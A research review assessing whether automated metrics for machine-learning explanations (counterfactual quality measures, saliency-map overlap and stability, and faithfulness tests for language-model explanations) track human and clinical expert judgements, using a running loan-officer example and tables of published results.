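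Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with combined quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). This correlation accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.49. The other six metrics had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

Those near-zero figures partly result from pooling datasets whose correlations ran in opposite directions. For mushrooms, sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For weight, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively with several ratings (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no correlation was significant. Higher diversity thus went with lower ratings for mushrooms but higher ratings for weight, and these effects largely cancelled out in the pooled data.

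Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for weight. This assumes that a higher score means a better rating, but on the questionnaire 1 meant "Definitely Yes" and 4 meant "Definitely No", and the paper does not mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If the researchers used the raw answers, every preference is reversed, and counterfactuals with higher trust scores got worse ratings. In either case, the correlations are the same size and the results still differ between datasets.

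A combination of weak metrics might still predict ratings well. Liedeker and colleagues tested all 127 combinations of seven metrics with five types of model. They scored each model by its R² on explanations not used to train it. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average rating and negative for anything worse.

| Model | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.474 |
| k-nearest neighbours | −0.887 |
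| Linear regression | −1.253 |
| XGBoost | −1.874 |

An R² of −1.253 means the squared errors were about 2.25 times as large as those from guessing the average. The fifth type, generalised additive models, often failed to produce a fit. Random forests did somewhat better at predicting satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, where 95 of the 127 combinations of metrics beat guessing the average. The best combination used three metrics and reached an R² of 0.33, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse. Some of that 0.33 is probably luck, because it is the highest of 127 results on 25 explanations.

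### What a sample of 30 can detect

The failed predictions are limited evidence against the metrics, because each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations and each model was fitted to just 20 to 24 of them. A linear regression with seven metrics can easily fit the noise in so few cases and then predict new ones badly, even if some of the metrics are moderately useful.

Liedeker and colleagues calculated that each dataset gave them an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or more for a single metric, or an R² of at least 0.40 for all seven metrics together. Detecting an R² of 0.15 would have taken about 89 explanations per dataset. They argue that this limited sensitivity is acceptable because a metric good enough to replace human judgement would have a large effect, and a correlation below 0.3 would have little practical use.

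That argument holds for replacing people with metrics, but a correlation of 0.3 might be enough for triage, and the study could not reliably detect a correlation that small within a single dataset. The average ratings also differed little between explanations, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the four-point scale, and were only modestly reliable, which limits how strongly any metric could correlate with them.

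The results may also depend on the single generation method and on the lay raters. A cardiologist could object to a counterfactual about heart disease that looks sensible to lay raters. The study did not test stability or the faithfulness measures used for attributions. Completeness comes closest because it uses SHAP scores, but it checks whether two explanations agree, not whether either matches the model. The weak results for these seven metrics therefore do not show that measures based on rerunning the explainer or removing features would also fail.

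### Measuring distance for a particular person

In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) got clearer results by asking people to choose between two counterfactuals for the same refused loan. In a pilot study, 20 crowd workers each made 20 such choices. They picked the counterfactual with better proximity about 63% of the time and the one with better sparsity about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

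The 63% figure depends on how the researchers chose the pairs. In each pair, one option was closer by ordinary distance and the other was closer by a distance that used the researchers' own guesses about which changes are hard, so every choice agreed with only one of the two measures. The result shows that ordinary distance matched people's preferences better than the distance based on guesses, but not how often it would match them in randomly chosen pairs.

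The workers disagreed about what was hard. One ranked education as the most difficult thing to change, while another gave credit score that position. The main study, with 41 people, therefore estimated a separate set of weights for each person:

personal distance = sum of w × |change in the feature| / range of the feature

The weight w is higher for features the person finds harder to change. If the refused applicant finds raising her income twice as hard as cutting her debt, and both features have the same range, her personal distance is 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the income option and 0.67 for the debt option. The debt option is therefore closer for her, although the income option is closer by ordinary distance.

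The researchers learned the weights from 25 choices in a first interview. In a second interview, they offered new pairs in which ordinary and personal distance favoured different options. People chose the option with the shorter personal distance 80.2% of the time. They also had limits on the changes they would accept. One participant ruled out an income increase of more than 20% because it would mean changing jobs.

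Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and the weights into a model that first discards options with an unacceptable change and then picks the remaining option with the shortest personal distance. It predicted 27 of 32 choices (84.4%). The researchers acknowledge that these choices came from the same study that had suggested the model. Both options were acceptable in all 32 choices, so the figure tests only the weights.

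These results show that a computed distance can predict preferences quite well once it includes information about the person. They are less useful to the loan officer because participants chose what they would be willing to do as applicants. A change that is easy to make isn't necessarily a good reason for a refusal, and the officer would need weights that reflect her own judgement instead of the applicant's. Personal distance ranks one applicant's options, and the study did not test whether it can also compare explanations given to different applicants.

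### Are simpler explanations better?

Many researchers treat simplicity as a sign of a good explanation. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for counterfactuals that tell people how to get a better decision, favors those that change fewer features because they are simpler to understand and act on. Stradiotti and colleagues describe low complexity as a common proxy for how well people can understand an attribution.

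The most basic measure of an attribution's complexity is the number of features with a non-zero score. Another is *entropy*, which also considers how evenly the scores are spread:

complexity = −(sum of p × log₂ p)

Here p is a feature's share of the total, ignoring signs. For the original loan applicant's attributions, (2, −1.5, 0.5, 0), the shares are 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 and 0, so the complexity is 1.41. An explanation with only one non-zero score gets 0. The useless explanation (1, 1, 1, 1), which stability tests miss, gets 2, the worst possible score for four features. But a program that gave every applicant (1, 0, 0, 0) would get a perfect score of 0.

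Complexity measures don't always give the same ranking. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, found correlations of about 0.54 to 0.66 between the rankings from three such measures.

For images, Colin and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing each heatmap as a JPEG, since simpler pictures compress to smaller files. Methods with simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful on the wolf and husky task, but the results on the leaves were inconclusive. Complexity also did not explain why heatmaps were no help with the foxes.

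*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski et al., 2025) analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 206 people. Participants scored complexity from −2 (too simple) through 0 (just right) to 2 (too complex). Satisfied participants mostly gave scores near 0, while dissatisfied participants more often gave scores at either end of the scale, which suggests that explanations can be too simple as well as too complex.

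An ordinary correlation would miss this pattern. If average satisfaction were 2, 4, 5, 4 and 2 at the five levels of complexity, the correlation would be exactly 0, even though complexity made a large difference. An indicator that always scores simpler explanations higher would rank those that leave out too much at the top. Such an indicator may also suit some readers better than others. Domnich and colleagues cite a finding that doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes, and in their own data, people with medical or machine-learning backgrounds had different rating patterns.

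The strongest predictors of satisfaction were feasibility, meaning whether someone could act on the suggested change, and belief that the change would work. The other ratings alone still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. But people supplied all of these ratings, so the ratings can't be used to decide which explanations a person should look at. Someone who liked an explanation may also have rated it highly on everything else.

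Measuring complexity would probably add little to the loan officer's queue, because software often shows only the top few reasons, which makes the explanations about equally complex. Stradiotti and colleagues had similarly limited the number of non-zero scores, so they left complexity out of their experiments.

### Why the results differ

The studies asked different questions, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

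| Study | Human measure | What was compared | Indicator or property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biessmann and Refiano | Task success | Three methods | Model's performance on masked images | Rankings differed |
| Colin and colleagues | Task success | Six methods | Deletion | Weak, possibly negative |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Task success | Individual heatmaps | Match with human-drawn boxes | r from −0.12 to 0.22 |
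| Zafar and colleagues | Task success | Two formats | Stability | Same format did better on both |
| Baer and colleagues | Task success | Four levels of correctness | Known correctness | r of about 0.35, from published averages |
| Liedeker and colleagues | Opinion | Individual counterfactuals | Seven metrics | r = 0.31 for one, near 0 for six |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Preference | Pairs for the same case | Personal distance | Matched 80% of choices |

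The two clearest positive results, from Baer and colleagues and Choudhury and colleagues, come from studies that removed other sources of variation. One study changed the correctness of the heatmaps but kept their appearance the same. The other compared two explanations of the same refusal, so the difficulty of the case could not affect the choice. The indicators were also based on unusually good information. One used the true correctness of the heatmaps, which nobody knows for a real network, and the other used each person's earlier choices.

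The loan officer's software would have neither advantage. It would have to compare explanations of different applications, some harder to judge than others, using only what it can compute from the model and the data. The studies by Nguyen and colleagues and by Liedeker and colleagues come closest to that situation and found the weakest relationships, but their human measures were also noisy, and neither study tested stability or faithfulness. None of the seven studies measured whether the stability or faithfulness of individual attributions tracks an expert's ratings of them.

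## Studies with clinicians and other specialists

Few studies both ask specialists about an explanation and score it by computer. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, counted 102 papers that applied explanation methods to medical images. Only 5% included both a computed measure and an evaluation by physicians, and more than half included neither.

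Specialists either mark the part of an image that matters, so that a computer can measure how much a heatmap overlaps it, or rate the heatmap itself. A doctor can give a low rating to a heatmap that overlaps the disease perfectly, so the two kinds of results need to be kept separate.

### Neurosurgeons rating brain-tumour heatmaps

Jin and colleagues asked six neurosurgeons to rate how closely the areas highlighted in heatmaps from 16 explanation methods matched their clinical judgement. The heatmaps were for a model that graded brain tumours from four types of MRI scan of the same patient. The survey used one case that the model had graded correctly and one that it had graded wrongly.

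One heatmap located the tumour very well on a type of scan called FLAIR, but the surgeon gave it only 75 out of 100 because it should have favoured a different type, T1C. Ordinary overlap measures do not account for that preference, so the researchers built a measure that takes the share of the heatmap inside the tumour on each type of scan and weights it by how much the model's accuracy depended on the tumour in that type. The weighting made little difference. The new measure correlated at 0.96 with the unweighted share, and each correlated at 0.43 with the surgeons' average ratings. Intersection over union correlated with those ratings at 0.26.

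The surgeons agreed poorly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16). If 0.16 is roughly the reliability of a single surgeon, the average of six has a reliability of 0.53, and a correlation of 0.43 would be about 0.59 after correcting for that unreliability.

All three measures need someone to outline the tumour first. The study also scored each method's faithfulness in two ways that need no outline from a doctor. The first is how much faster the model's accuracy falls when features are removed in the heatmap's order rather than at random. The second uses another model, which the researchers trained on artificial tumours so that they knew which features it relied on, and measures the share of the heatmap that falls on those features. Here are six of the 16 methods.

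| Method | Surgeons' average rating (0 to 1) | Faithfulness by removal | Faithfulness on artificial tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Plain gradient | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| GradCAM | 0.0 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

LIME scored highest for faithfulness on the removal test, but the surgeons gave it nearly the lowest rating. Across all 16 methods, the correlation with the surgeons' ratings, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.19 for removal and 0.27 for the artificial tumours. With 16 data points, neither differs reliably from zero. The ratings also cover very few scans, so this is weak evidence either way. It is also evidence about methods rather than single explanations.

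### Overlap with regions that radiologists marked

Far more data exists on how well explanations overlap with the regions experts mark. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others outline them again. The second group's overlap with the first gave a human baseline. GradCAM was the best of the seven explanation methods tested, but its intersection over union was 27% lower than this baseline on average, and 76% lower for lung lesions. Its highest-scoring pixel also landed inside the marked region 29% less often than the point a radiologist picked.

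Even the radiologists' outlines overlapped only moderately. Their highest average overlap was 0.72, for enlarged hearts, and GradCAM scored higher than they did on two findings with vague borders, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation. A low overlap score therefore does not always mean that a heatmap is bad.

It is also unclear whether a bad score reflects a problem with the model or with the heatmap. The model recognised support devices, such as tubes, almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969, but GradCAM's overlap for them was only 0.163. The model may have relied on something else in the image, or it may have used the tubes but GradCAM, which stretches a 14 by 14 grid over the whole X-ray, was too coarse to trace them. Saporta and colleagues point out that overlap alone can't separate these cases, so a hospital might reject a good model because its heatmap was inaccurate.

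In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) scored eight saliency methods against regions that had already been marked on X-rays with pneumothorax (air around the lung) or pneumonia. They added a test of stability by retraining the model and measuring how similar the new heatmaps looked to the old ones, on a scale where 1 means identical.

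XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of an image, had the highest overlap for both diseases and was the most stable under retraining, with a similarity of 0.64 for pneumothorax and 0.84 for pneumonia. This suggests that stability is a decent proxy for what a radiologist wants, but XRAI failed the test of replacing the network's weights with random ones. Its heatmaps for the random network resembled the originals more than heatmaps of two different X-rays usually resemble each other. Some of its stability and overlap must therefore have come from the image rather than from anything the model had learned.

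SmoothGrad was the least stable of the eight methods under retraining, at 0.18 and 0.27. But it did best on two of the stability tests by Agarwal and colleagues, which altered the input, and the neurosurgeons rated it highest. These three results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and models were different.

As a further comparison, Arun and colleagues averaged all the marked regions from the training and validation images into a single map and used it for every X-ray, regardless of the model or patient. On pneumonia, this map beat every method except XRAI. Chest diseases tend to appear in the same places, so a heatmap can score well just by highlighting a likely spot. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tests for this by comparing a box around a finding with same-sized copies in other positions. Radiologists' boxes beat the copies in all four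 versions of the test, but boxes derived automatically from models did not.

Heatmaps can also be compared with where radiologists look. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists. On one measure, heatmaps came about as close to a radiologist's gaze as other radiologists' gaze did. This is encouraging if the goal is to imitate attention, but gaze is a poor record of radiologists' reasons because they also look at healthy areas to rule things out.

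In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration treat stability and overlap as separate requirements. They propose scoring medical explanations for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order. They tried two explanation methods on artificial mammograms, where the position of each lesion is known exactly. The heatmaps changed noticeably with radiation dose and image rotation, even where the model's accuracy held steady. They conclude that a method can be consistent but still implausible.

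### Radiologists rating single heatmaps

The largest case-by-case comparison here is in an appendix to *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025). Two radiologists each rated heatmaps for 400 X-rays, 50 for each of eight findings. They used a scale from 1 (mostly irrelevant regions) to 5 (mostly relevant regions with almost nothing irrelevant). They did not see the boxes that earlier experts had drawn around the findings.

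| Indicator | Correlation with radiologist 1 | Correlation with radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast between the inside and outside of the box | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Intersection over union with the box | 0.46 | 0.43 |

These rank correlations are much higher than most found with lay people. One reason is that the rating question was about overlap. Another is that the figures pool eight findings, so part of the correlation may only reflect that some findings are easier to locate than others.

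A second analysis removes that problem by comparing two models' heatmaps of the same X-rays. The radiologists rated both sets, and the researchers correlated the difference in rating with the difference in score. The correlations were 0.69 for contrast and 0.67 for overlap. As with the personal distances of Choudhury and colleagues, the indicator did best in comparisons within one case.

A hospital could not use either indicator to choose which X-rays experts should review, though, because both require an expert to draw a box on every X-ray first, which is the work that triage is supposed to save. The heatmaps also showed where an image-generating model located a finding that the researchers had named in the prompt, rather than explaining a diagnosis.

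Other recent studies collected expert ratings in ways that can't answer the question:

- In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 chest X-ray heatmaps an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correct predictions, so nobody can tell whether the heatmaps of wrong ones would have scored any lower.
- For *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), three radiologists rated their trust in the predictions and the clarity of the explanations, and a program measured overlap. The ratings were then averaged by tumour type and explanation method, which hides any agreement on single cases.
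- *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), about a muscle disease, comes closer. It combines overlap, a deletion-based faithfulness score and the views of seven radiologists, who saw heatmaps chosen to cover the full range of overlap scores. But they filled in the satisfaction scale for the explanations overall.

A better design would include explanations known to be bad. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) did this with three radiologists and 160 X-rays. Ten of the heatmaps were random blotches, and ten were made from the true outline of the disease. If radiologists call the random ones useful, their other ratings deserve less weight.

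Experts may also rate the general idea of an explanation more than the specific explanation they see. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians saw two kinds of explanation while diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Their usefulness ratings for the two were strongly correlated, and they used the two names interchangeably in their written comments.

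Outside imaging, specialists have agreed more about which explanation method is better overall than about individual cases, as in the intensive-care study by Yeo and colleagues.

### Whether a strange heatmap reveals a wrong diagnosis

Five of the six neurosurgeons said they would look at heatmaps to verify the model's decisions. For 12 of the 16 methods, heatmaps matched the tumour significantly better when the prediction was right. But the scores for right and wrong predictions overlapped so much that Jin and colleagues doubt a doctor would notice the difference.

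Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran a much larger test in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*. They trained two models on X-rays from one US hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a given finding. Between 47% and 66% of the findings it reported were false alarms, so the test included many errors that saliency maps might flag.

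The indicator was *enrichment*, the share of the heatmap that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills half the image and 80% of the heatmap falls on it, enrichment is 1.6. A heatmap spread evenly over the image gets 1. Enrichment is a crude, automatic version of plausibility that needs no expert to mark the disease. For one of the models, a convolutional network, the table compares how well enrichment and the model's own confidence separated true findings from false alarms.

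| Hospital | AUROC of enrichment | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (where the model was trained) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Enrichment was no better than guessing at the two US hospitals. Combining it with confidence and a check on whether mirroring the X-ray changed the prediction never raised the AUROC meaningfully. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site. In Hanoi, the combination made the convolutional network's error detection worse. The combined score counted heatmap concentration against a finding because, at NIH, more concentrated heatmaps were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence. In Hanoi, they were associated with fewer errors.

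The heatmaps revealed little because when the model confidently reports a disease that isn't there, the strong evidence it found is usually in the chest too. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's reported findings had an enrichment below 1. A reader who distrusted only those findings would have accepted nearly every false alarm.

Heatmaps added some information about diseases the models had missed, but only after the researchers refitted the combined score with correct diagnoses from the new hospital. Even then, AUROC rose by at most about 0.05.

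Confidence was useless in the football study by Stradiotti and colleagues, where the task was to find bad explanations rather than wrong predictions. A hospital that uses confidence to catch wrong diagnoses might therefore still need another way to catch bad explanations.

Enrichment only measures whether the model focused on the chest, whereas a radiologist might notice that it had focused on the wrong lung. No radiologist took part in the error-detection test, so the results can't show how a person would have interpreted the heatmaps.

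### What doctors do with explanations

The most favourable result comes from *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists read 912 CT images first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But some of the improvement may be due to seeing the same images twice. The heatmaps were also unusually good, with an average overlap of 0.72 with the marked tumours. The result is little help in predicting how a radiologist would respond to a wrong answer with a convincing heatmap.

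The limited evidence on that situation is not reassuring. In interviews and comments, the neurosurgeons tended to assume that a heatmap showed exactly how the model had decided, so they tended to accept or reject its suggestion depending on whether the heatmap looked right. This is sensible only if heatmaps are faithful to the model and look odd when it is wrong, and Jin and colleagues found little support for either condition.

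Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading medical images did worse when computer-generated marks were deliberately put in the wrong places. Neither experiment shows that stable or faithful explanations would have helped. To test this, researchers would have to give doctors wrong predictions with explanations that differ in measured stability or faithfulness, and count how many errors the doctors caught.

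### How many cases a proper test would need

Only the study of 400 chest X-rays compared an indicator with experts' ratings across many individual cases, and that indicator was overlap. None of the studies reports a case-by-case correlation between experts' ratings of explanations and the stability or faithfulness of those explanations.

Such a study would need about 85 explanations to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, assuming perfectly reliable ratings. If experts agreed as poorly as the neurosurgeons did, it would need about 160 explanations with six experts rating every one, or about 540 with a single expert.

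## Written explanations by language models

A computer can check an attribution because every score belongs to a feature and implies something about what happens when that feature changes. A written explanation such as "Her income comfortably outweighs her debts" implies much less. It gives no amounts and doesn't mention how long the applicant has been in her job. The omission could mean that the model ignored that feature or only that the sentence is short. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* that training rewards a language model directly for doing tasks well but only indirectly for explaining its answers faithfully.

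A written explanation is easier to check when it only restates numbers. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) had language models turn tables of SHAP scores into short narratives. Another language model then extracted each feature's rank, sign and value from the narrative, and a program compared them with the table. Suppose the narrative for the original loan applicant is "Her income helped most, followed by her time in the job, while her debts counted slightly against her." All three signs are right, so the sign accuracy is 3/3. But debts should rank second and time in the job third, so the rank accuracy is 1/3.

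This method tests the narrative against the table, so it misses errors in the SHAP scores themselves. Narratives can also include general claims that no table can confirm, such as "high earners rarely default". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried assessing these claims with *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". Perplexity might therefore work as a rough measure of plausibility, although the researchers warn that it should be used with care.

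Researchers mostly test a language model's explanation of its own answer by changing something and observing what happens to the answer, because there is usually no table to compare the explanation with.

### Inserting a consideration

Suppose a lender asks a language model whether to approve an applicant who earns £48,000, owes £9,000 and has spent six years in her job. The model gives "approve" a probability of 0.80 and explains that her income is well above her debts.

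A tester then adds that she is recovering from an illness. The probability of "approve" falls to 0.40, so the answer becomes "refuse", and the new explanation is that her debts are high for her income. This explanation fails the test because it leaves out the illness, which changed the answer. Wang and colleagues use a related test called *biasing features*. The tester biases the examples in the prompt towards a particular answer, and an explanation fails if it does not reflect that bias.

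A test that only counts changed answers misses insertions that matter but don't change the answer. For example, an insertion that lowered the probability of "approve" from 0.80 to 0.55 would still leave "approve" as the answer. An explanation that repeated the whole application would also never fail the test, because it would mention everything.

The *Correlational Counterfactual Test*, which Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the size of the change instead. The tester makes many insertions and calculates the correlation between how much each one changes the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it (1 for yes, 0 for no). Here are five invented insertions for the applicant.

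| Inserted fact | Probability of "approve" | Size of the change | Mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost her job last week | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Is recovering from an illness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rents her home | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Has a savings account | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Owns a bicycle | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.46, but it would be 0.93 if the explanations had mentioned the illness and left out the rented home. Repeating the whole application in every explanation no longer helps, because whether a detail is mentioned then never varies and so cannot correlate with anything.

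Counting mentions is still crude, because "We approved her despite her illness" and "we refused her because of her illness" both get a 1. The model also writes a new explanation after each insertion, so the test measures how the model tends to explain similar cases, not whether the explanation the officer received is faithful. Getting a correlation for every application would take many extra runs per case. Pooling the insertions from many applications takes fewer, but the result then describes the model as a whole and can't be used to order a review queue.

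### Corrupting the reasoning

If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a tester can damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the model writes "She earns £48,000. Her debts are under a fifth of that. She can afford the loan." *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* examines four ways of altering such a text, all taken from work by Lanham and colleagues in 2023:

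- *Early answering* keeps only the first third of the reasoning.
- *Filler tokens* replaces all of it with dots.
- *Adding mistakes* changes a step, for example to "Her debts are twice that", and lets the model continue from there.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the reasoning. Here the answer should stay the same, since the meaning has not changed.

For the first three, the score is the drop in the probability of the original answer. If "approve" falls from 0.80 to 0.78 when dots replace the reasoning, the score is 0.02 and the reasoning made almost no difference. If it falls to 0.30, the score is 0.50.

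A large drop shows that the model used the text, but the text may still be incomplete. A model biased against people who have been ill could react to an applicant's illness by writing a paragraph about debt, then base its answer on that paragraph without ever mentioning the illness. A small drop is also ambiguous, because on an easy application the model might give the same answer without writing anything, and its stated reasons could still be the right ones. Putting low scores first would therefore tend to send the officer easy cases, much as comprehensiveness did with the safest applicant.

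### Asking again

Software can also run the same question through the model several times, or reword it, and compare the explanations. Wang and colleagues minimised randomness by having their models always pick the most probable next word. With that setting, the officer learns little from repeating a question, but rewording it still works.

Comparing two texts is harder than comparing two lists of scores because texts with nearly the same words can have opposite meanings, as in "her income outweighs her debts" and "her debts outweigh her income". One option is to extract the reasons each text gives and calculate their intersection over union.

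Another option is to compare *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used embeddings to compare narratives written by language models with those written by experts. Altering the logic of a matching narrative changed its similarity to the expert's version in most cases, so embeddings capture at least some of the logic as well as the topic.

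As with attributions, a model that explained every approval with the same line would get a perfect stability score.

### Comparing the causes of the answer and the explanation

*CC-SHAP* calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and then compares the two patterns. If the applicant's income accounts for most of the answer but the explanation depends mainly on the words about her job, the patterns differ and the explanation gets a low score. The test works for explanations written before or after the answer, but it is slow because it needs SHAP scores for every word of the explanation.

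*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* makes a similar comparison using *activation patching*, in which a tester copies internal values from one run of the network into another and observes how the output changes. This is meant to avoid inputs, such as a page of dots, that the model may never have seen in training. The test requires access to the network's internals, which a lender using a commercial model would not normally have.

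*Simulatability*, which can be measured without such access, is how much more accurately another model or a person can predict the answer after reading the explanation. However, an explanation such as "she can afford the loan, so approve it" can improve predictions just by stating the answer, even though it contains no evidence about how the model reached it.

### Whether the tests detect unfaithful explanations

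Finding out which of these tests work requires explanations that are known to be unfaithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* introduces Causal Diagnosticity, a method that creates such explanations by editing the facts stored in a model.

The researchers edit one copy of a model so that it treats Rihanna as a researcher, and another so that it treats her as a lawyer. When asked "Is Rihanna a singer?", both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. For the first copy, a faithfulness test should give this explanation a better score than "No, she is a lawyer". The test's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs of explanations that it ranks correctly, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

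The researchers did this for four tasks (checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions) and two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each average below is the simple mean of a test's eight published figures.

| Test | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Early answering | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
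| CC-SHAP (reasoning before the answer) | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

The filler tokens test, which uses the simplest corruption, was the only one that did significantly better than guessing for both models on every task. Several other tests performed close to guessing on average.

Measuring the size of the change made a big difference. On the fact-checking task with Qwen, filler tokens scored 0.828 when the researchers measured the drop in probability, but exactly 0.500 when they recorded only whether the answer changed. The second method counts a pair of explanations as a tie when neither removal changes the answer, however much the drops differ. This supports the reasoning behind the Correlational Counterfactual Test. However, the researchers could not evaluate that test or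 any other based on insertions, because an insertion makes the model write a new explanation and the prepared pair no longer applies.

The 0.73 warrants caution for two reasons. In the main experiments, the researchers edited the model by putting the new fact in its prompt, so a test could do well by favouring explanations that agree with the prompt, which is easier than detecting what a model learned in training. When they changed Qwen's weights instead, the results were similar except on fact-checking. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations to highlight the edited fact. Explanations the model wrote itself generally gave lower scores, though the difference was not statistically significant.

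Some of the edits probably failed. A successfully edited model should predict the explanation that matches its edit better than the other one. This was true of nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, perhaps because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. The lowest and highest figures for CC-SHAP, 0.32 and 0.94, both come from the analogies, so neither is strong evidence about CC-SHAP.

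How the explanation is corrupted also affects the scores. The filler-token test originally replaced every character with three dots. Replacing the whole explanation with a single set of three dots improved the test's scores on every task except counting, where they stayed about the same. Long rows of dots are unlike ordinary text, so their strangeness may cause part of the drop in probability, as with blanked-out patches in photographs.

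### When the tests disagree

*Quantization* stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Wang and colleagues measured its effect on explanations with two faithfulness tests, biasing features and CC-SHAP. The tests gave opposite results for one compressed version of Qwen2.5-14B. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of explanations that passed the biasing-features test fell from 90.0% to 41.8%, while the CC-SHAP score rose from 0.819 to 0.895, the highest of any model version on that task. A developer who ran only one test would have concluded that compression made the explanations worse or better depending on which test they chose.

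Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that two other tests produced opposite results on about half of the explanations. The first test rewrites an explanation to support a different answer, shows it to the model and checks whether the model switches to that answer. The second averages three checks, one of which is very similar to the first test.

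Some of that disagreement may come from the cut-off. The averaged test scores explanations from 0 to 1, and Dhaini and colleagues labelled the top quarter on each dataset as faithful. If the rewriting test passed three quarters of them, the two tests would have to label at least half of the explanations differently, even if they ranked them in a similar order. But if the rewriting test passed half of them, two unrelated tests would also be expected to differ on half. Either way, whether an explanation is labelled "faithful" depends heavily on the test used.

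Dhaini and colleagues also checked whether explanations with better faithfulness scores were more useful as examples in a prompt. Choosing the most faithful explanations instead of random ones raised the models' accuracy by about one percentage point on average with either test, while choosing the least faithful lowered it by about four. Individual results varied much more. On school mathematics problems, picking explanations by the rewriting test raised one model's accuracy by 37 points and lowered another's by 41.

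The study is limited as evidence about ordinary explanations because its examples came from questions the model had got wrong, and the researchers then had it explain the *correct* answer. It is hard to say what a faithful explanation would be for an answer the model did not originally give. The study also measured how useful the explanations were to a model, and a person might find different ones useful.

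### Early comparisons with human ratings

Most early attempts to score written explanations automatically ignored the model and compared the text with a *reference*, an explanation that a person had written or approved. Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, tested how well such scores match people's opinions. They used ExBAN, a collection of explanations that 85 people wrote for three diagrams of causes and effects. One diagram shows that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Another 56 people rated explanations from 1 to 7 for clarity and informativeness.

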